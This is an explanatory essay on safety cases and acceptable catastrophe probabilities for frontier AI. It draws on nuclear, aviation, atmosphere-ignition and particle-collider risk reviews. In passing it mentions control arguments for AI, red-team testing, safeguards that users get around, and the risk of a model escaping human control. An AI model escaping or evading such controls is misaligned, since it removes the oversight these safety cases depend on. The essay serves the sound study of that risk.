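# Safety cases and catastrophe probabilities that experts will not call zero

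## What a safety case is and why experts will not write zero

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe in a given use. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, aircraft and offshore oil platforms. Since 2024 the idea has spread to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), and developers now publish such arguments about their own systems. The AI versions mostly concern catastrophe, a large-scale harm whose size and time span the author has to state, such as thousands of deaths within a year. They conclude that the risk is "low" or "very low but not negligible", but not that it is zero.

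Experts decline to put the probability of a catastrophe at zero for several reasons, and each reason calls for different evidence. An outsider may take this as an admission that the catastrophe could well happen, and a specialist may take it as a formality. Either can be right, depending on the reason.

### Claim, argument and evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective is the claim the developer wants to establish, for instance that a risk is below a stated level. The argument explains why the claim holds, and the evidence, such as test results and expert reports, supports the steps of the argument. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds: who can use the system, how, and with which safeguards running. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise, so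 the burden of proof is on the developer.

Their own example sketches a safety case for a large language model that anyone with a free online account can use. The claim is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The supporting argument is an inability argument, meaning that the model is safe because it lacks the skill to cause the harm. Experts list the capabilities that would make such an event possible, and the developer shows that the model has none of them. The evidence consists of the experts' findings, the results of capability tests and a report by outside testers who attacked the model. The scope includes an expiry condition. The tests allow a margin for how much users might improve the model's performance over a year with better prompts and supporting software. Once real improvements use up that margin, the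 developer has to write a new case.

Buhl and colleagues offer this only as an illustration and do not vouch for its soundness. Even if a model fails every test for dangerous capabilities, the results alone cannot establish the figure of one in ten million. That requires an argument, which authors are tempted to skip. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object to a published AI template that rests the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. The wording of the claim is also a problem, because no set of tests could show that the risk is zero.

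### From reactors to language models

Safety cases began in Britain, where the nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Elsewhere in energy, petrochemicals and transport, safety meant following design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach, because a company could comply with every rule without examining how its own plant might fail. Regulations of 1992 made safety cases compulsory for British offshore installations. By 2014, three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case written in Goal Structuring Notation, a kind of flow chart that links claims to the evidence supporting them. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents, and that critics say they give false assurance, although most practitioners think they work.

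*Safety Cases*, published by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues in March 2024, was the first full treatment of the subject for frontier AI. They define a safety case as a rationale that a deployed AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, meaning that the estimated probability over a set period is below an acceptable level, such as 0.1%. They group the arguments a developer can make into four types: that the model is unable to cause the harm, that controls around the model would stop it, that the model is trustworthy and would not cause it, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge the model safe. Buhl and colleagues published on the subject later that year. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases a research programme, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety policies.

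Both founding papers therefore describe safety as a probability of harm below a risk threshold, not as the absence of risk. The threshold is the highest probability of a stated harm that a decision-maker will accept. If the period in Clymer and colleagues' example is one year, their illustrative threshold of 0.1% is ten thousand times as high as the other paper's illustrative one in ten million, for harms of roughly similar size.

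Feakins and colleagues think AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made sound decisions throughout its design, and flight tests are one step among many. In a typical AI safety case, the developer argues at the end of development that it looked for danger and found none. The criticism seems fair, and it gives experts one reason not to write zero, because the search may have missed something. Better engineering would not reduce the probability to zero either. Feakins and colleagues point out that a nuclear plant always carries some chance of a radioactive spill, because it has to handle radioactive material. The risk left after all the evidence and safeguards is called residual risk, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it.

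### What the number measures

Safety cases use "probability" in two senses. One is frequency, the share of cases in which something happens over a long run of similar cases, such as engine failures per million flights. The other is degree of belief, which is how confident a person is, or ought to be, given the evidence. Only the second sense applies to a catastrophe that has never happened, because it has no track record. Frequencies, such as how often a safeguard fails in testing, may inform the estimate, but the final number for a catastrophe expresses somebody's confidence.

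A second distinction causes more practical trouble. An estimate is a best guess at the probability. A bound is a figure that the probability is argued not to exceed. Suppose a developer runs a safeguard *n* times, independently, and it never fails. If the true chance of failure per run is *p*, the chance of a clean record is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean runs, then, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about one in 1,000. The true rate could be one in a billion. It could be zero. The bound reflects how much testing the developer did, and pushing it down to one in ten million by testing alone would take about thirty million clean runs, all of them representative of real use.

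People outside the field often mistake an upper bound for an estimate. *Fears over factoids* (Close, 2007) describes a case from British television. Three CERN theorists had used the survival of the Earth and other bodies to argue that running a particle collider for ten years carried at most a one in 50 million risk of catastrophe. The BBC's *Horizon* programme applied the figure to a different machine and a different feared mechanism, and told its audience that some scientists saw "a 1 in 50 million chance" of a catastrophe, without saying that the figure was an upper bound. The slip is easy to make. Close, a particle physicist writing to correct it, described another study as showing that the chances of catastrophe were "at least" one part in 10¹⁹, where the sense plainly requires "at most".

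### Why zero is unavailable

In 2007 Jos Engelen, then chief scientific officer of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, told Elizabeth Kolbert of *The New Yorker* that a pen has a non-zero chance of falling through a table. Quantum tunnelling makes this possible, so a physicist who is asked whether it can happen has to answer yes. Cramer (2009), in *Humans and Estimating Probability*, makes the same point about a person walking through a brick wall and puts the odds at one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ or less.

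The more general obstacle has nothing to do with physics. Bayes' rule states how a degree of belief in a hypothesis H should change on seeing evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

If P(H) is zero, the right-hand side of Bayes' rule is zero whatever E is. Someone who starts at exactly zero must therefore keep believing the disaster is impossible, even while watching it begin. A starting probability of one in a million can rise to about 1%, which is high enough to act on, after evidence that is ten thousand times more likely if H is true than if it is false. For this reason, statisticians advise reserving zero for logical contradictions. The real chance of the event may still be zero, but an expert who declines to write zero is describing the evidence, and evidence about the physical world does not reach certainty.

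Institutions still feel pressure to write zero. Critics of CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) feared that it might create a black hole that could swallow the Earth, and *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) traces CERN's written assurances up through the organisation. The underlying analysis found no risk "of any significance", the safety report based on it found "no conceivable danger", and the committee above that excluded "any possibility". All three relied on the same analysis, so the added certainty came from how the statements were drafted.

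The pressure to say zero is understandable. Cramer thinks people naturally hear "very improbable" as "possible, and worth worrying about", and the public reaction to the collider supports this. Gillies (2024), in *Angels & Demons, Tom Hanks and Peter Higgs*, recalls lawsuits, death threats and reports of schools closing on the day CERN switched the machine on. Many physicists still kept the scientific wording. Dacey (2010), in *Breathe easy, the LHC still won't swallow the Earth*, asked CERN's John Ellis whether physicists should just tell the media that there was no chance. "I'm a scientist," Ellis replied. "We deal in probabilities."

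Knowing that a catastrophe's probability is above zero settles very little, because a decision depends on how far above zero it is and what keeps it there. Discover's *Talking About LHC Safety* gives the example of a jar of tomato sauce that might conceivably hold a virus capable of ending humanity. The chance is not strictly zero and the stakes could hardly be higher, but people still open jars of tomato sauce.

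### Three reasons for declining to say zero

A theorist who had recently joined one of the LHC experiments ended *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) by denying any belief that the collider would end the world, then added, "but I cannot prove it". A sentence like that can mean at least three things.

An expert's refusal to write zero can mean that an accepted theory assigns the event a tiny formal probability, as with Engelen's pen. Nothing is left to investigate here, because the theory has passed its tests, somebody has done the calculation, and every proposed threshold is far above one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A safety case can report the figure without further analysis. But nobody should be that confident in the calculation itself, which raises a more serious doubt.

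Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The theory, the model built on it or the arithmetic could be wrong, and any of these counts as argument failure. Cramer's example is the American insurer AIG, which covered packages of home loans before the 2008 crash on the assumption that each borrower's default was independent of the others. To illustrate with invented numbers, if one loan in twenty defaults, the chance that ten given loans all default is about one in ten trillion under that assumption. But if house prices fall everywhere at once, the defaults are no longer independent, and the true figure may be close to the chance of such a fall. More data on individual borrowers would not have exposed the error. Addressing this kind of doubt requires critics with no stake in the result,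 or a second argument that does not share the premises of the first.

Or the expert may know of a pathway, a described sequence of events leading to the catastrophe, that nobody has yet excluded. Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist, raised such an objection to the LHC analysis in 2008. By Johnson's account, Plaga argued, without predicting disaster, that very small black holes might pass through the dense stars whose survival the analysis relied on, so the stars' survival could not rule out such black holes. Answering this kind of objection requires a measurement or observation that bears on the pathway, or a safeguard that blocks it, and rechecking the rest of the analysis does not help.

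No established theory of language models yields a probability of catastrophe, so a developer who declines to write zero either doubts the safety argument or knows of a way the model could still cause one. Both are possible under the inability argument that Clymer and colleagues describe, which holds that a model is not capable of causing the harm. It requires a red team, people who play the attacker, to list the ways a model could cause the harm and devise test tasks that stand in for them. If the model can do one of the tasks, the developer knows of an open pathway to harm and needs a safeguard for it. If the model fails them all, the conclusion still depends on the red team having been about as inventive as the model's future users. Clymer and colleagues admit that this is hard to justify, since the team is unlikely to think of every strategy. A second red team might help, but rerunning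 the same tasks would not. If a developer reports only that the risk is "very low but not negligible", readers can't tell whether a safeguard or a second red team would bring it down.

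## Deciding how much probability of catastrophe is acceptable

Nobody can judge a claim that a risk is "very low" until someone has set a limit on acceptable risk. Every developer that releases a model accepts some probability of catastrophe, whether or not it writes the figure down. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, found that companies had started to list the model capabilities that would worry them but had no clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. Testing cannot determine the limit, because choosing it is a value judgement. The choice also involves arithmetic, and careless mistakes can put the limit off by many orders of magnitude.

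### Setting the limit before the estimate

In 1999 physicists reviewed the safety of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, without an agreed figure for acceptable risk. According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003), the laboratory's reviewers derived several upper bounds on the probability that the machine would destroy the Earth during its ten-year life, and wrote that one of them, about one in 10,000, still left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they dropped the phrase and declined to say what limit would be acceptable. The CERN theorists who derived the one in 50 million bound wrote that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. If the true probability for each ten-year run were as high as their bound, the chance of destroying the Earth during those 50 million runs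 would be about 63%.

Kent thinks a risk figure can look like public relations for a decision already made if no threshold was set beforehand. Koessler and colleagues have the same worry about AI companies, which have strong incentives to accept whatever number comes out. Fixing a threshold in advance prevents this, but a company that needs a figure below one in 100,000 can still adjust its uncertain inputs until it gets one. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies assign different assessors to the steps of a pathway to harm, so that one person estimates the chance of acquiring a weapon and another the chance of releasing it.

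Koessler and colleagues would count a technology's benefits when setting the risk threshold, since a more useful technology may justify a higher one. Counting the benefits again after estimating the risk would let a company justify exceeding its own limit.

They also think regulators have a better claim than companies to choose the figure, because most of the harm would fall on outsiders. Britain has a precedent for this. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), its workplace safety regulator, recounts that Sir Frank Layfield's 1986 report on the Sizewell B nuclear plant recommended that the HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, because "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". American officials licensed reactors for years without directly addressing the question "how safe is safe enough?", according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety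 Goal Policy*, a 2025 history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They had no method for quantifying the risk until 1975, and they settled their safety goals only in 1986, seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island.

### What a threshold has to specify

A risk threshold needs both a probability, such as one in 100,000, and a specified harm. Deaths are the easiest harm to count. Regulators usually set one limit on the risk to any single person and a separate societal limit on accidents that kill many people at once. A safety case about catastrophe needs a societal limit with a specified number of deaths.

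The next decision is which pathways the figure covers. American regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each from explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the overall level about the same. A developer that applies a fixed limit to each pathway can double its total allowance just by describing six pathways instead of three.

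The time period that a risk limit covers needs the same care. Koessler and colleagues note that a 12-month period suits the business cycle but could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. A limit covering each model's whole service life would include that case, but estimating risk over a longer period is harder. There is less to decide about geography, because people use these models everywhere and the harm could occur anywhere.

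A limit on acceptable risk can apply to total risk or to marginal risk, the risk that one system adds to what would exist without it. Marginal risk is the natural measure for dangers that predate AI, such as cyberattacks. A danger that only AI could create, such as a model escaping human control, has no earlier risk to subtract. Koessler and colleagues insist on stating the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% increase in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% increase in shark attack deaths.

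The choice of baseline causes more trouble. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that developers variously compare their models with unaided humans, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. It warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which every comparison looks harmless while the total risk climbs. If each release is allowed to be 10% riskier than the one before, the risk can grow almost sevenfold over twenty releases. Using competitors as the baseline is no better, because each company can then use the others' recklessness to justify its own.

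A complete threshold might require that all of a developer's models together add no more than one in 100,000 to the annual probability of an event that kills 1,000 or more people anywhere, compared with what that probability would be if the developer had released none of them.

### What other industries allow

Many regulators have published figures that one could borrow. The British limits come from the Health and Safety Executive's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), and the aviation figure comes from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration. Documents from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and from EPRI, the power industry's research institute, show that American regulators and plant operators use the reactor figures as working goals. The Swiss figure comes from a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite.

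| Field | Event | Limit | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British industry | Death of a given worker | 1 in 1,000 | Per year | HSE |
| British industry | Death of a given member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Per year | HSE |
| British industry, "broadly acceptable" level | Death of a given person | 1 in 1 million | Per year | HSE |
| Major British industrial site | Accident killing 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | Per year | HSE |
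| US airliners | A failure condition that would kill two or more | About 1 in 1 billion | Per flight hour, for each such condition | FAA |
| US reactors | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 | Per reactor-year | NRC |
| US reactors | Large early release of radioactivity | 1 in 100,000 | Per year | EPRI |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | Accident killing 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion (unacceptable above this) | Per year | Koessler and colleagues |

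For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the survey found acceptable levels between one in a million and one in 100 billion per year. Buhl and colleagues use an illustrative level of one in ten million for AI, which is within this range. Clymer and colleagues use an illustrative 0.1%, which, if it is a yearly figure, is 1,000 times the highest level in the range.

Risk limits from other industries are hard to apply to AI, partly because of their units. An airliner's flight hours can be counted, but a language model may run as a million copies at once, and nobody has established whether an hour of that counts as one hour or a million. Under aviation's limit of one in a billion per hour, counting it as one hour allows about a 1 in 114,000 chance of catastrophe per year, while counting it as a million allows a 1 in 1,000 chance every hour. The FAA also does not rely on the number alone. It requires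 that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and it warns that meeting the number is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. It has kept the same values since the Concorde programme because the resulting safety record has been acceptable, but no such record can exist for a catastrophe that ends or cripples a civilisation.

The societal limits offer little guidance on larger accidents because they diverge widely when extended. HSE derived its figure for 50 deaths from the chemical and fuel installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risk ministers had judged, after improvements, to be just tolerable. HSE's staff extend the limit to larger accidents by lowering the permitted frequency in proportion to the deaths. The Dutch nuclear rule that Koessler and colleagues report is stricter for large accidents. It allows 10⁻⁵/*N*² per year for an accident with 10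 × *N* deaths, so ten times the deaths requires a hundredth of the probability. At 1,000 deaths, the British limit is one in 100,000 per year and the Dutch limit is one in a billion. For the deaths of all 8.2 billion people alive, the British limit would be about 10⁻¹² per year and the Dutch limit about 10⁻²³, a difference of a factor of roughly 80 billion. HSE says its criterion may not hold even for a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

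Both extrapolations also treat the death of everyone as a very large industrial accident. After an industrial accident, survivors investigate, compensate the bereaved and change the rules, and later generations are born, but none of this can happen after extinction.

### From one in 50 million to 120 deaths

Kent's contribution was to ask what a bound of one in 50 million amounts to when the harm is the death of everyone. With a world population of about six billion at the time, the calculation is

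2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120

Multiplying the probability of catastrophe by the world's population, taken here as 6 billion, gives the expected number of deaths, which is the average over many imagined repetitions of the same gamble. If the probability is one in 50 million, one repetition in 50 million kills everybody and the rest kill nobody. The weakest of the Brookhaven reviewers' revised bounds, one in 100,000, gives 60,000 expected deaths.

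Kent is confident that the authorities would not have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public, and argues that a gamble with an average toll of 120 deaths is at least as bad. The argument assumes that *N* deaths are at least *N* times as bad as one death, and that a gamble is no better than suffering its average outcome for certain (risk aversion). Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of these premises. Alvaro de Rújula, who led CERN's panel, called multiplying the probability of catastrophe by the number of deaths "absurd", but that objection does not identify which premise is wrong.

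One in 50 million is a bound, not an estimate, so Kent is not claiming that the collider would kill 120 people on average. Kent argues that anyone who offers a bound as sufficient reassurance should be willing to go ahead even if the probability were as high as the bound, and otherwise needs further evidence. The Brookhaven reviewers said they had further evidence from theoretical arguments, which Kent deliberately left aside. Kent's reasoning seems sound, and it also applies to AI. A developer who can show only that a risk is below one in 100,000 has to be ready to defend running a risk of one in 100,000.

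Kent then derives a limit consistent with existing policy. Britain's radiological protection board would not accept more than a one in a million chance per year of certain nuclear waste site accidents that would typically kill about five people. If the acceptable probability falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for a catastrophe that kills six billion people is about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Counting future generations lowers the limit further. If ten billion people live in each century of the billion years that the Earth has left, extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁷ lives. This is roughly ten million times the present population, so the limit becomes 10⁻²² per year.

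The last step is the most disputable, and Kent concedes that it is controversial. It assumes that the death of everyone would be far worse than the death of almost everyone, and anyone who disagrees has no reason to accept 10⁻²². No set of test results on a language model could support either figure, so a developer who accepts the whole argument needs a different kind of evidence, or a reason to think the model cannot cause extinction at all.

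### Adding up people, models and years

Suppose a regulator takes HSE's "broadly acceptable" level of one in a million per year and applies it to an AI catastrophe that would kill all 8.2 billion people. Each person's own risk looks trivial beside the background risk of death, which HSE puts at about one in a hundred per year averaged over a lifetime. The expected number of deaths is

10⁻⁶ × 8.2 × 10⁹ = 8,200 per year

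Both descriptions are correct. The individual figure is a reasonable guide when a hazard kills people separately, but misleading when everyone would die together. Keeping expected deaths below one per year would require an annual probability limit of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Now suppose that developers release thirty models a year and that each model may carry a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe over its service life. If the risks are independent, the probability that at least one of a year's models causes a catastrophe is

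1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)³⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁴

or about one in 3,300. After ten years of such releases it is about one in 330. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, each year's models carry about 2.5 million expected deaths. If it would kill 1,000 people, they carry 0.3. The same threshold could be reckless or rather strict, depending on the harm.

Independence is the cautious assumption here. If the models share weaknesses, so that one trick defeats all their safeguards, several may fail together, and the chance of at least one catastrophe falls below the sum of their individual risks, which it can never exceed. But shared weaknesses also mean that failures come in clusters. Confusing a limit per model with a limit per model per year would be a larger error. If one in 100,000 is an annual limit and each model stays in service for three years, ninety models are running at any time, and the annual risk is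 about one in 1,100.

It is more useful to start with a limit for the whole industry and divide it among the models. If the limit is a one in a million chance of catastrophe per year and thirty models share it equally, each is allowed about one in 30 million. No developer can do this division alone, because it depends on how many models the others release. A regulator or an agreement among developers has to set the industry's total, and until one does, setting a threshold for a single model requires guessing about the rest of the market.

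### Rival rules for accepting a risk

So far the threshold has been a fixed number. HSE bases this kind of rule on equity, meaning that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, so a risk above the limit is unacceptable whatever the benefits to others. That suits catastrophe, because most of the people at risk have not agreed to it. The main objection is that the rule is only as good as the risk estimate. HSE notes that fixed limits may push assessors towards worst cases that hardly resemble reality. Frontier AI has so little incident data that one competent team could easily estimate a risk above the limit and another a risk below it.

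A fixed limit also gives a developer no reason to reduce risk further once it has met the limit. British law deals with this by requiring companies to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A company must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This rule probably reduces risk more than the limits do. In 1999/2000, about one British construction worker in 21,000 died on the job, far below the tolerable maximum of one in 1,000.

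ALARP's main weakness is its vagueness, which is worse for catastrophic risks. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, was written for inspectors of major-hazard sites. It valued a statistical death avoided at about £1.65 million and mentioned a suggestion that costs might have to reach ten times the benefits before a company could refuse a safety measure. Take a measure that halves a one in a million annual risk of killing everyone. It avoids 4,100 expected deaths a year, worth £6.8 billion, so a developer might have to spend up to £68 billion a year on it. The rule was designed for much smaller decisions, such as whether to install another valve. It also starts from established good practice, which frontier AI mostly lacks.

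One approach is to weigh the risk against the benefits. People can die because a useful technology wasn't built, so a rule that ignores benefits will sometimes cause more deaths than it prevents. If a model would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, a one in a million annual risk of extinction would be acceptable, because it amounts to 8,200 expected deaths. The risk would be far too high if future generations were counted. HSE objects that pure weighing sets no upper limit on risk, so a large enough benefit could justify any risk. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis works poorly with deep uncertainty and with harms that nobody can price. Kent accepts that benefits matter but points out that they can at most show that a risk is justified, not that it is negligible.

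Some people would ignore any probability below a floor, because nobody can investigate every conceivable disaster and everyday life would stop if people tried. Officials at CERN and Brookhaven discussed one version, the asteroid test, under which a man-made extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, roughly one in a billion per year. Kent sees no reason why one risk should excuse another that people could avoid. An industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not defend itself by saying that far more people die of natural causes. Risks below a floor can also add up, since a thousand separate activities at one in a billion each make a total risk of one in a million. Scientists may also set floors too high out of habit. Kent wrote in an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, that researchers often dismiss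 a hypothesis that has a 1% chance of being right, which is sensible in ordinary work but alarming when the hypothesis is that the world will end.

The precautionary principle reverses the burden of proof, so an activity may not proceed until someone has shown that it is safe. The case for it is strongest where the harm is irreversible and there will be no second attempt. Safety cases already borrow from it by presuming a system unsafe until shown otherwise. Taken strictly, however, the principle forbids everything, because no evidence brings a probability to zero. Critics told Kent that very strict limits would halt progress. Kent replied that the limits were less utopian than they looked, since more theory and a cautious series of preliminary experiments could have substantially lowered the upper bounds on the collider risk. That is a good argument for delaying a particular project, but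 someone must still decide what counts as "shown", which requires a threshold for acceptable probability.

HSE combines several of these rules. A risk above an upper limit is unacceptable in practice, whatever the benefits. ALARP applies in a middle region, and regulators rarely ask for further reductions in the bottom one. For a catastrophe that could end a civilisation, it is worth keeping the upper limit, applied to the industry's total risk, and applying ALARP below it. The bottom region is harder to defend, because a probability that would be trivial for one person can still mean thousands of expected deaths when a whole civilisation is at risk.

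### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Estimates of AI risk are poor, which makes it hard for a developer to apply a risk threshold directly to a particular AI system. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest using the risk threshold to set a capability threshold. A company first sets its risk threshold, then builds a risk model, which traces pathways from what an AI system can do to the harm. It uses the risk model to find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would cross the risk threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold, and reaching it triggers extra safeguards. In day-to-day decisions the company tests for the capability, because it can measure that much more reliably than it can estimate the risk.

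An example with invented numbers shows the steps. Suppose a model may add at most one in 10,000 per year to the probability of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Experts put the chance that a capable group tries such an attack in a given year, using the model, at one in 50. Without the model the group would succeed one time in 1,000, and with it the chance of success is *p*. The threshold requires

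0.02 × (*p* − 0.001) ≤ 0.0001

so *p* can be at most 0.006. The capability threshold is the point at which the model's help would raise the group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.6%, and the developer needs tests that can detect help of that size. If safeguards deny the model's help to nine groups in ten, the permitted *p* rises to about 5%.

The result depends heavily on inputs that the developer may not have. If the chance of an attempt is one in five instead of one in 50, the permitted *p* without safeguards drops from 0.6% to 0.15%. Governments hold much of the intelligence on who might attempt an attack, while companies know what their models can do. For reasons like this, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. For instance, a company might have to notify its board or a regulator when an estimate exceeds the threshold.

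Reactor regulation took a similar route. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee proposed limits on deaths and a limit of one in 10,000 per reactor-year on large-scale melting of the fuel, which engineers could analyse more directly. The committee doubted that anyone could show melting to be much rarer than that, given sabotage and earthquakes, so it added a separate limit on the chance of a large release once the fuel had melted. The equivalent for AI would be one limit on dangerous capability and another on the chance that the safeguards fail once the capability is there. EPRI reports that studies of severe accidents found significant margins between the limits on reactor damage and release and the health goals behind them, but nobody has done a comparable check for an AI capability threshold.

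Later work has mostly tried to supply the missing risk models. Ziosi and colleagues describe a 2025 framework that picks representative scenarios, breaks each into steps and estimates the risk without AI. It then uses test scores as a proxy for how much a model changes each step, and combines the results into an overall figure. Researchers have applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Ziosi and colleagues also cite the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers to leave a safety margin for errors in testing, later gains in capability and safeguards that users get around.

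Their review found that most developers still rely on capability thresholds that show a harm is possible but not how likely it is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's framework 4% for setting a risk tolerance, because the developer promises to bring risk to an "acceptable" level without defining that level. The assessors accept the developer's point that the science is immature, but they still want a maximum probability and severity for each type of risk, since the company will be operating with some tolerance in any case.

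## Ruling out a mechanism with physics: the bomb test and the colliders

Physicists have argued that the probability of some feared catastrophes is below even Kent's strict limit of 10⁻¹⁵ per year, because known physics rules out the mechanism or because the same process has already occurred many times in nature without harm. Such natural occurrences are called natural experiments. The collider reviews relied heavily on them, while the bomb makers had only a calculation.

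### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942 Edward Teller warned colleagues that an atomic bomb might start a fusion reaction in the air and burn off the atmosphere. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project, called this "the ultimate catastrophe" and thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk it. Emil Konopinski, C. Marvin and Teller wrote up the analysis in report LA-602, dated 1946, but the physicists had done the main calculations before the first bomb test in 1945.

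A nuclear fire can spread through air only if the reactions heat the air faster than the hot air loses energy as radiation. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the two rates, using pessimistic assumptions about how readily nitrogen nuclei react. The losses exceeded the gains at every temperature they considered. The margin was smallest just above 100 billion degrees, where the losses were still about 1.6 times the gains. Reaching that temperature would have taken a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, far larger than any then planned. Even then, electrons would have passed energy to light through Compton scattering, cooling the air faster still.

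A factor of 1.6 is a small safety margin when the atmosphere is at risk, and the three physicists called it disquieting that the margin shrank so quickly as the temperature rose. They also admitted that the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations. The argument was persuasive because the fire had to overcome several obstacles, and the bombs of the day fell far short of overcoming the first.

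Popular accounts often give the risk as "three in a million". The figure comes from a 1959 magazine article in which the novelist Pearl Buck reported a conversation with Compton. According to Buck, about three in a million was the threshold above which Compton would have stopped the project, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, denied that there had ever been such a probability. LA-602 supports Bethe, because it compares energy gains with energy losses and contains no probability.

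### Strangelets and the Moon

The collider fears began with a reader's letter, which by Johnson's account *Scientific American* printed in July 1999. The letter asked whether Brookhaven's Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) could make a black hole. Frank Wilczek, a physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, replied that it could not, but added that it might make "strangelets". Newspapers reported this, and the laboratory's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a review.

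A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing many strange quarks, which are heavier relatives of the quarks in ordinary nuclei. Some people feared that a strangelet would convert every nucleus it touched into more strange matter, until the Earth was a dense ball about a hundred metres across. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, found that this would require four things. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, and very small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do damage. The collider would have to be able to make such lumps. The lumps would also have to be negatively charged, because positively charged ones would repel nuclei.

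The reviewers thought each of these unlikely. Nobody had found strange matter, theory suggested that small lumps would fall apart, and heavy-ion collisions looked like a poor way of making them. A negatively charged lump would also need more strange quarks than a positive one, which makes it harder to produce. The theory of quarks is well established, but physicists cannot solve its equations exactly for a lump of matter, so the reviewers trusted the theory only where it left a margin of many orders of magnitude.

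The Moon provided a natural experiment because it has plenty of iron in its surface and no atmosphere to stop cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space that include iron nuclei. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that about 10²⁸ energetic iron–iron collisions had taken place there in five billion years, and the Moon had not turned into strange matter. The plan for RHIC was 2 × 10¹¹ gold–gold collisions.

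This argument fails under some assumptions. The CERN theorists behind the one in 50 million bound supposed that only gold nuclei make strangelets, only at RHIC's energies or above, and always at rest relative to the centre of the collision. On the Moon such a strangelet would hit the ground at high speed and break up, whereas at RHIC it would sit still. They turned instead to collisions between cosmic rays in deep space, which sometimes leave slow debris that ends up in new stars. A dangerous strangelet would make its star explode, and astronomers see only a few such explosions per galaxy in a thousand years. But this bound does not hold if strangelets decay after, say, a millionth of a second, because they would disappear before any star formed but might still do harm in a laboratory.

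Jaffe and colleagues replied that these assumptions would not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely, and that no bound is possible if critics may assume arbitrarily bad physics. Their reply is fair, but it also means that their case for RHIC's safety depended on theory, with the Moon as supporting evidence, so the lunar count was never a bound independent of theory.

Later measurements removed some of the guesswork. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) reported that RHIC produced particles in the proportions expected at a temperature of about 1.6 trillion degrees. They compared making a strangelet in such heat to making an ice cube in a furnace. RHIC had also collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, and the results fit the same model. This supports treating the Moon's iron as a stand-in for gold. LHC collisions would be at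 least as hot and would have fewer surplus protons and neutrons from which to build a strangelet, so the LHC was less likely to make one than machines that had already run.

### Vacuum decay and the problem of survivors

Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state. If it is not, a violent enough collision might create a bubble of a lower state, which would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees counted the cosmic-ray collisions whose effects could have reached the Earth by now, and found about 10⁴⁷ comparable to RHIC's. Jaffe and colleagues divided RHIC's planned 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by this number and got a bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the chance of disaster. The speed of the collision products does not matter here, because a bubble would expand either way.

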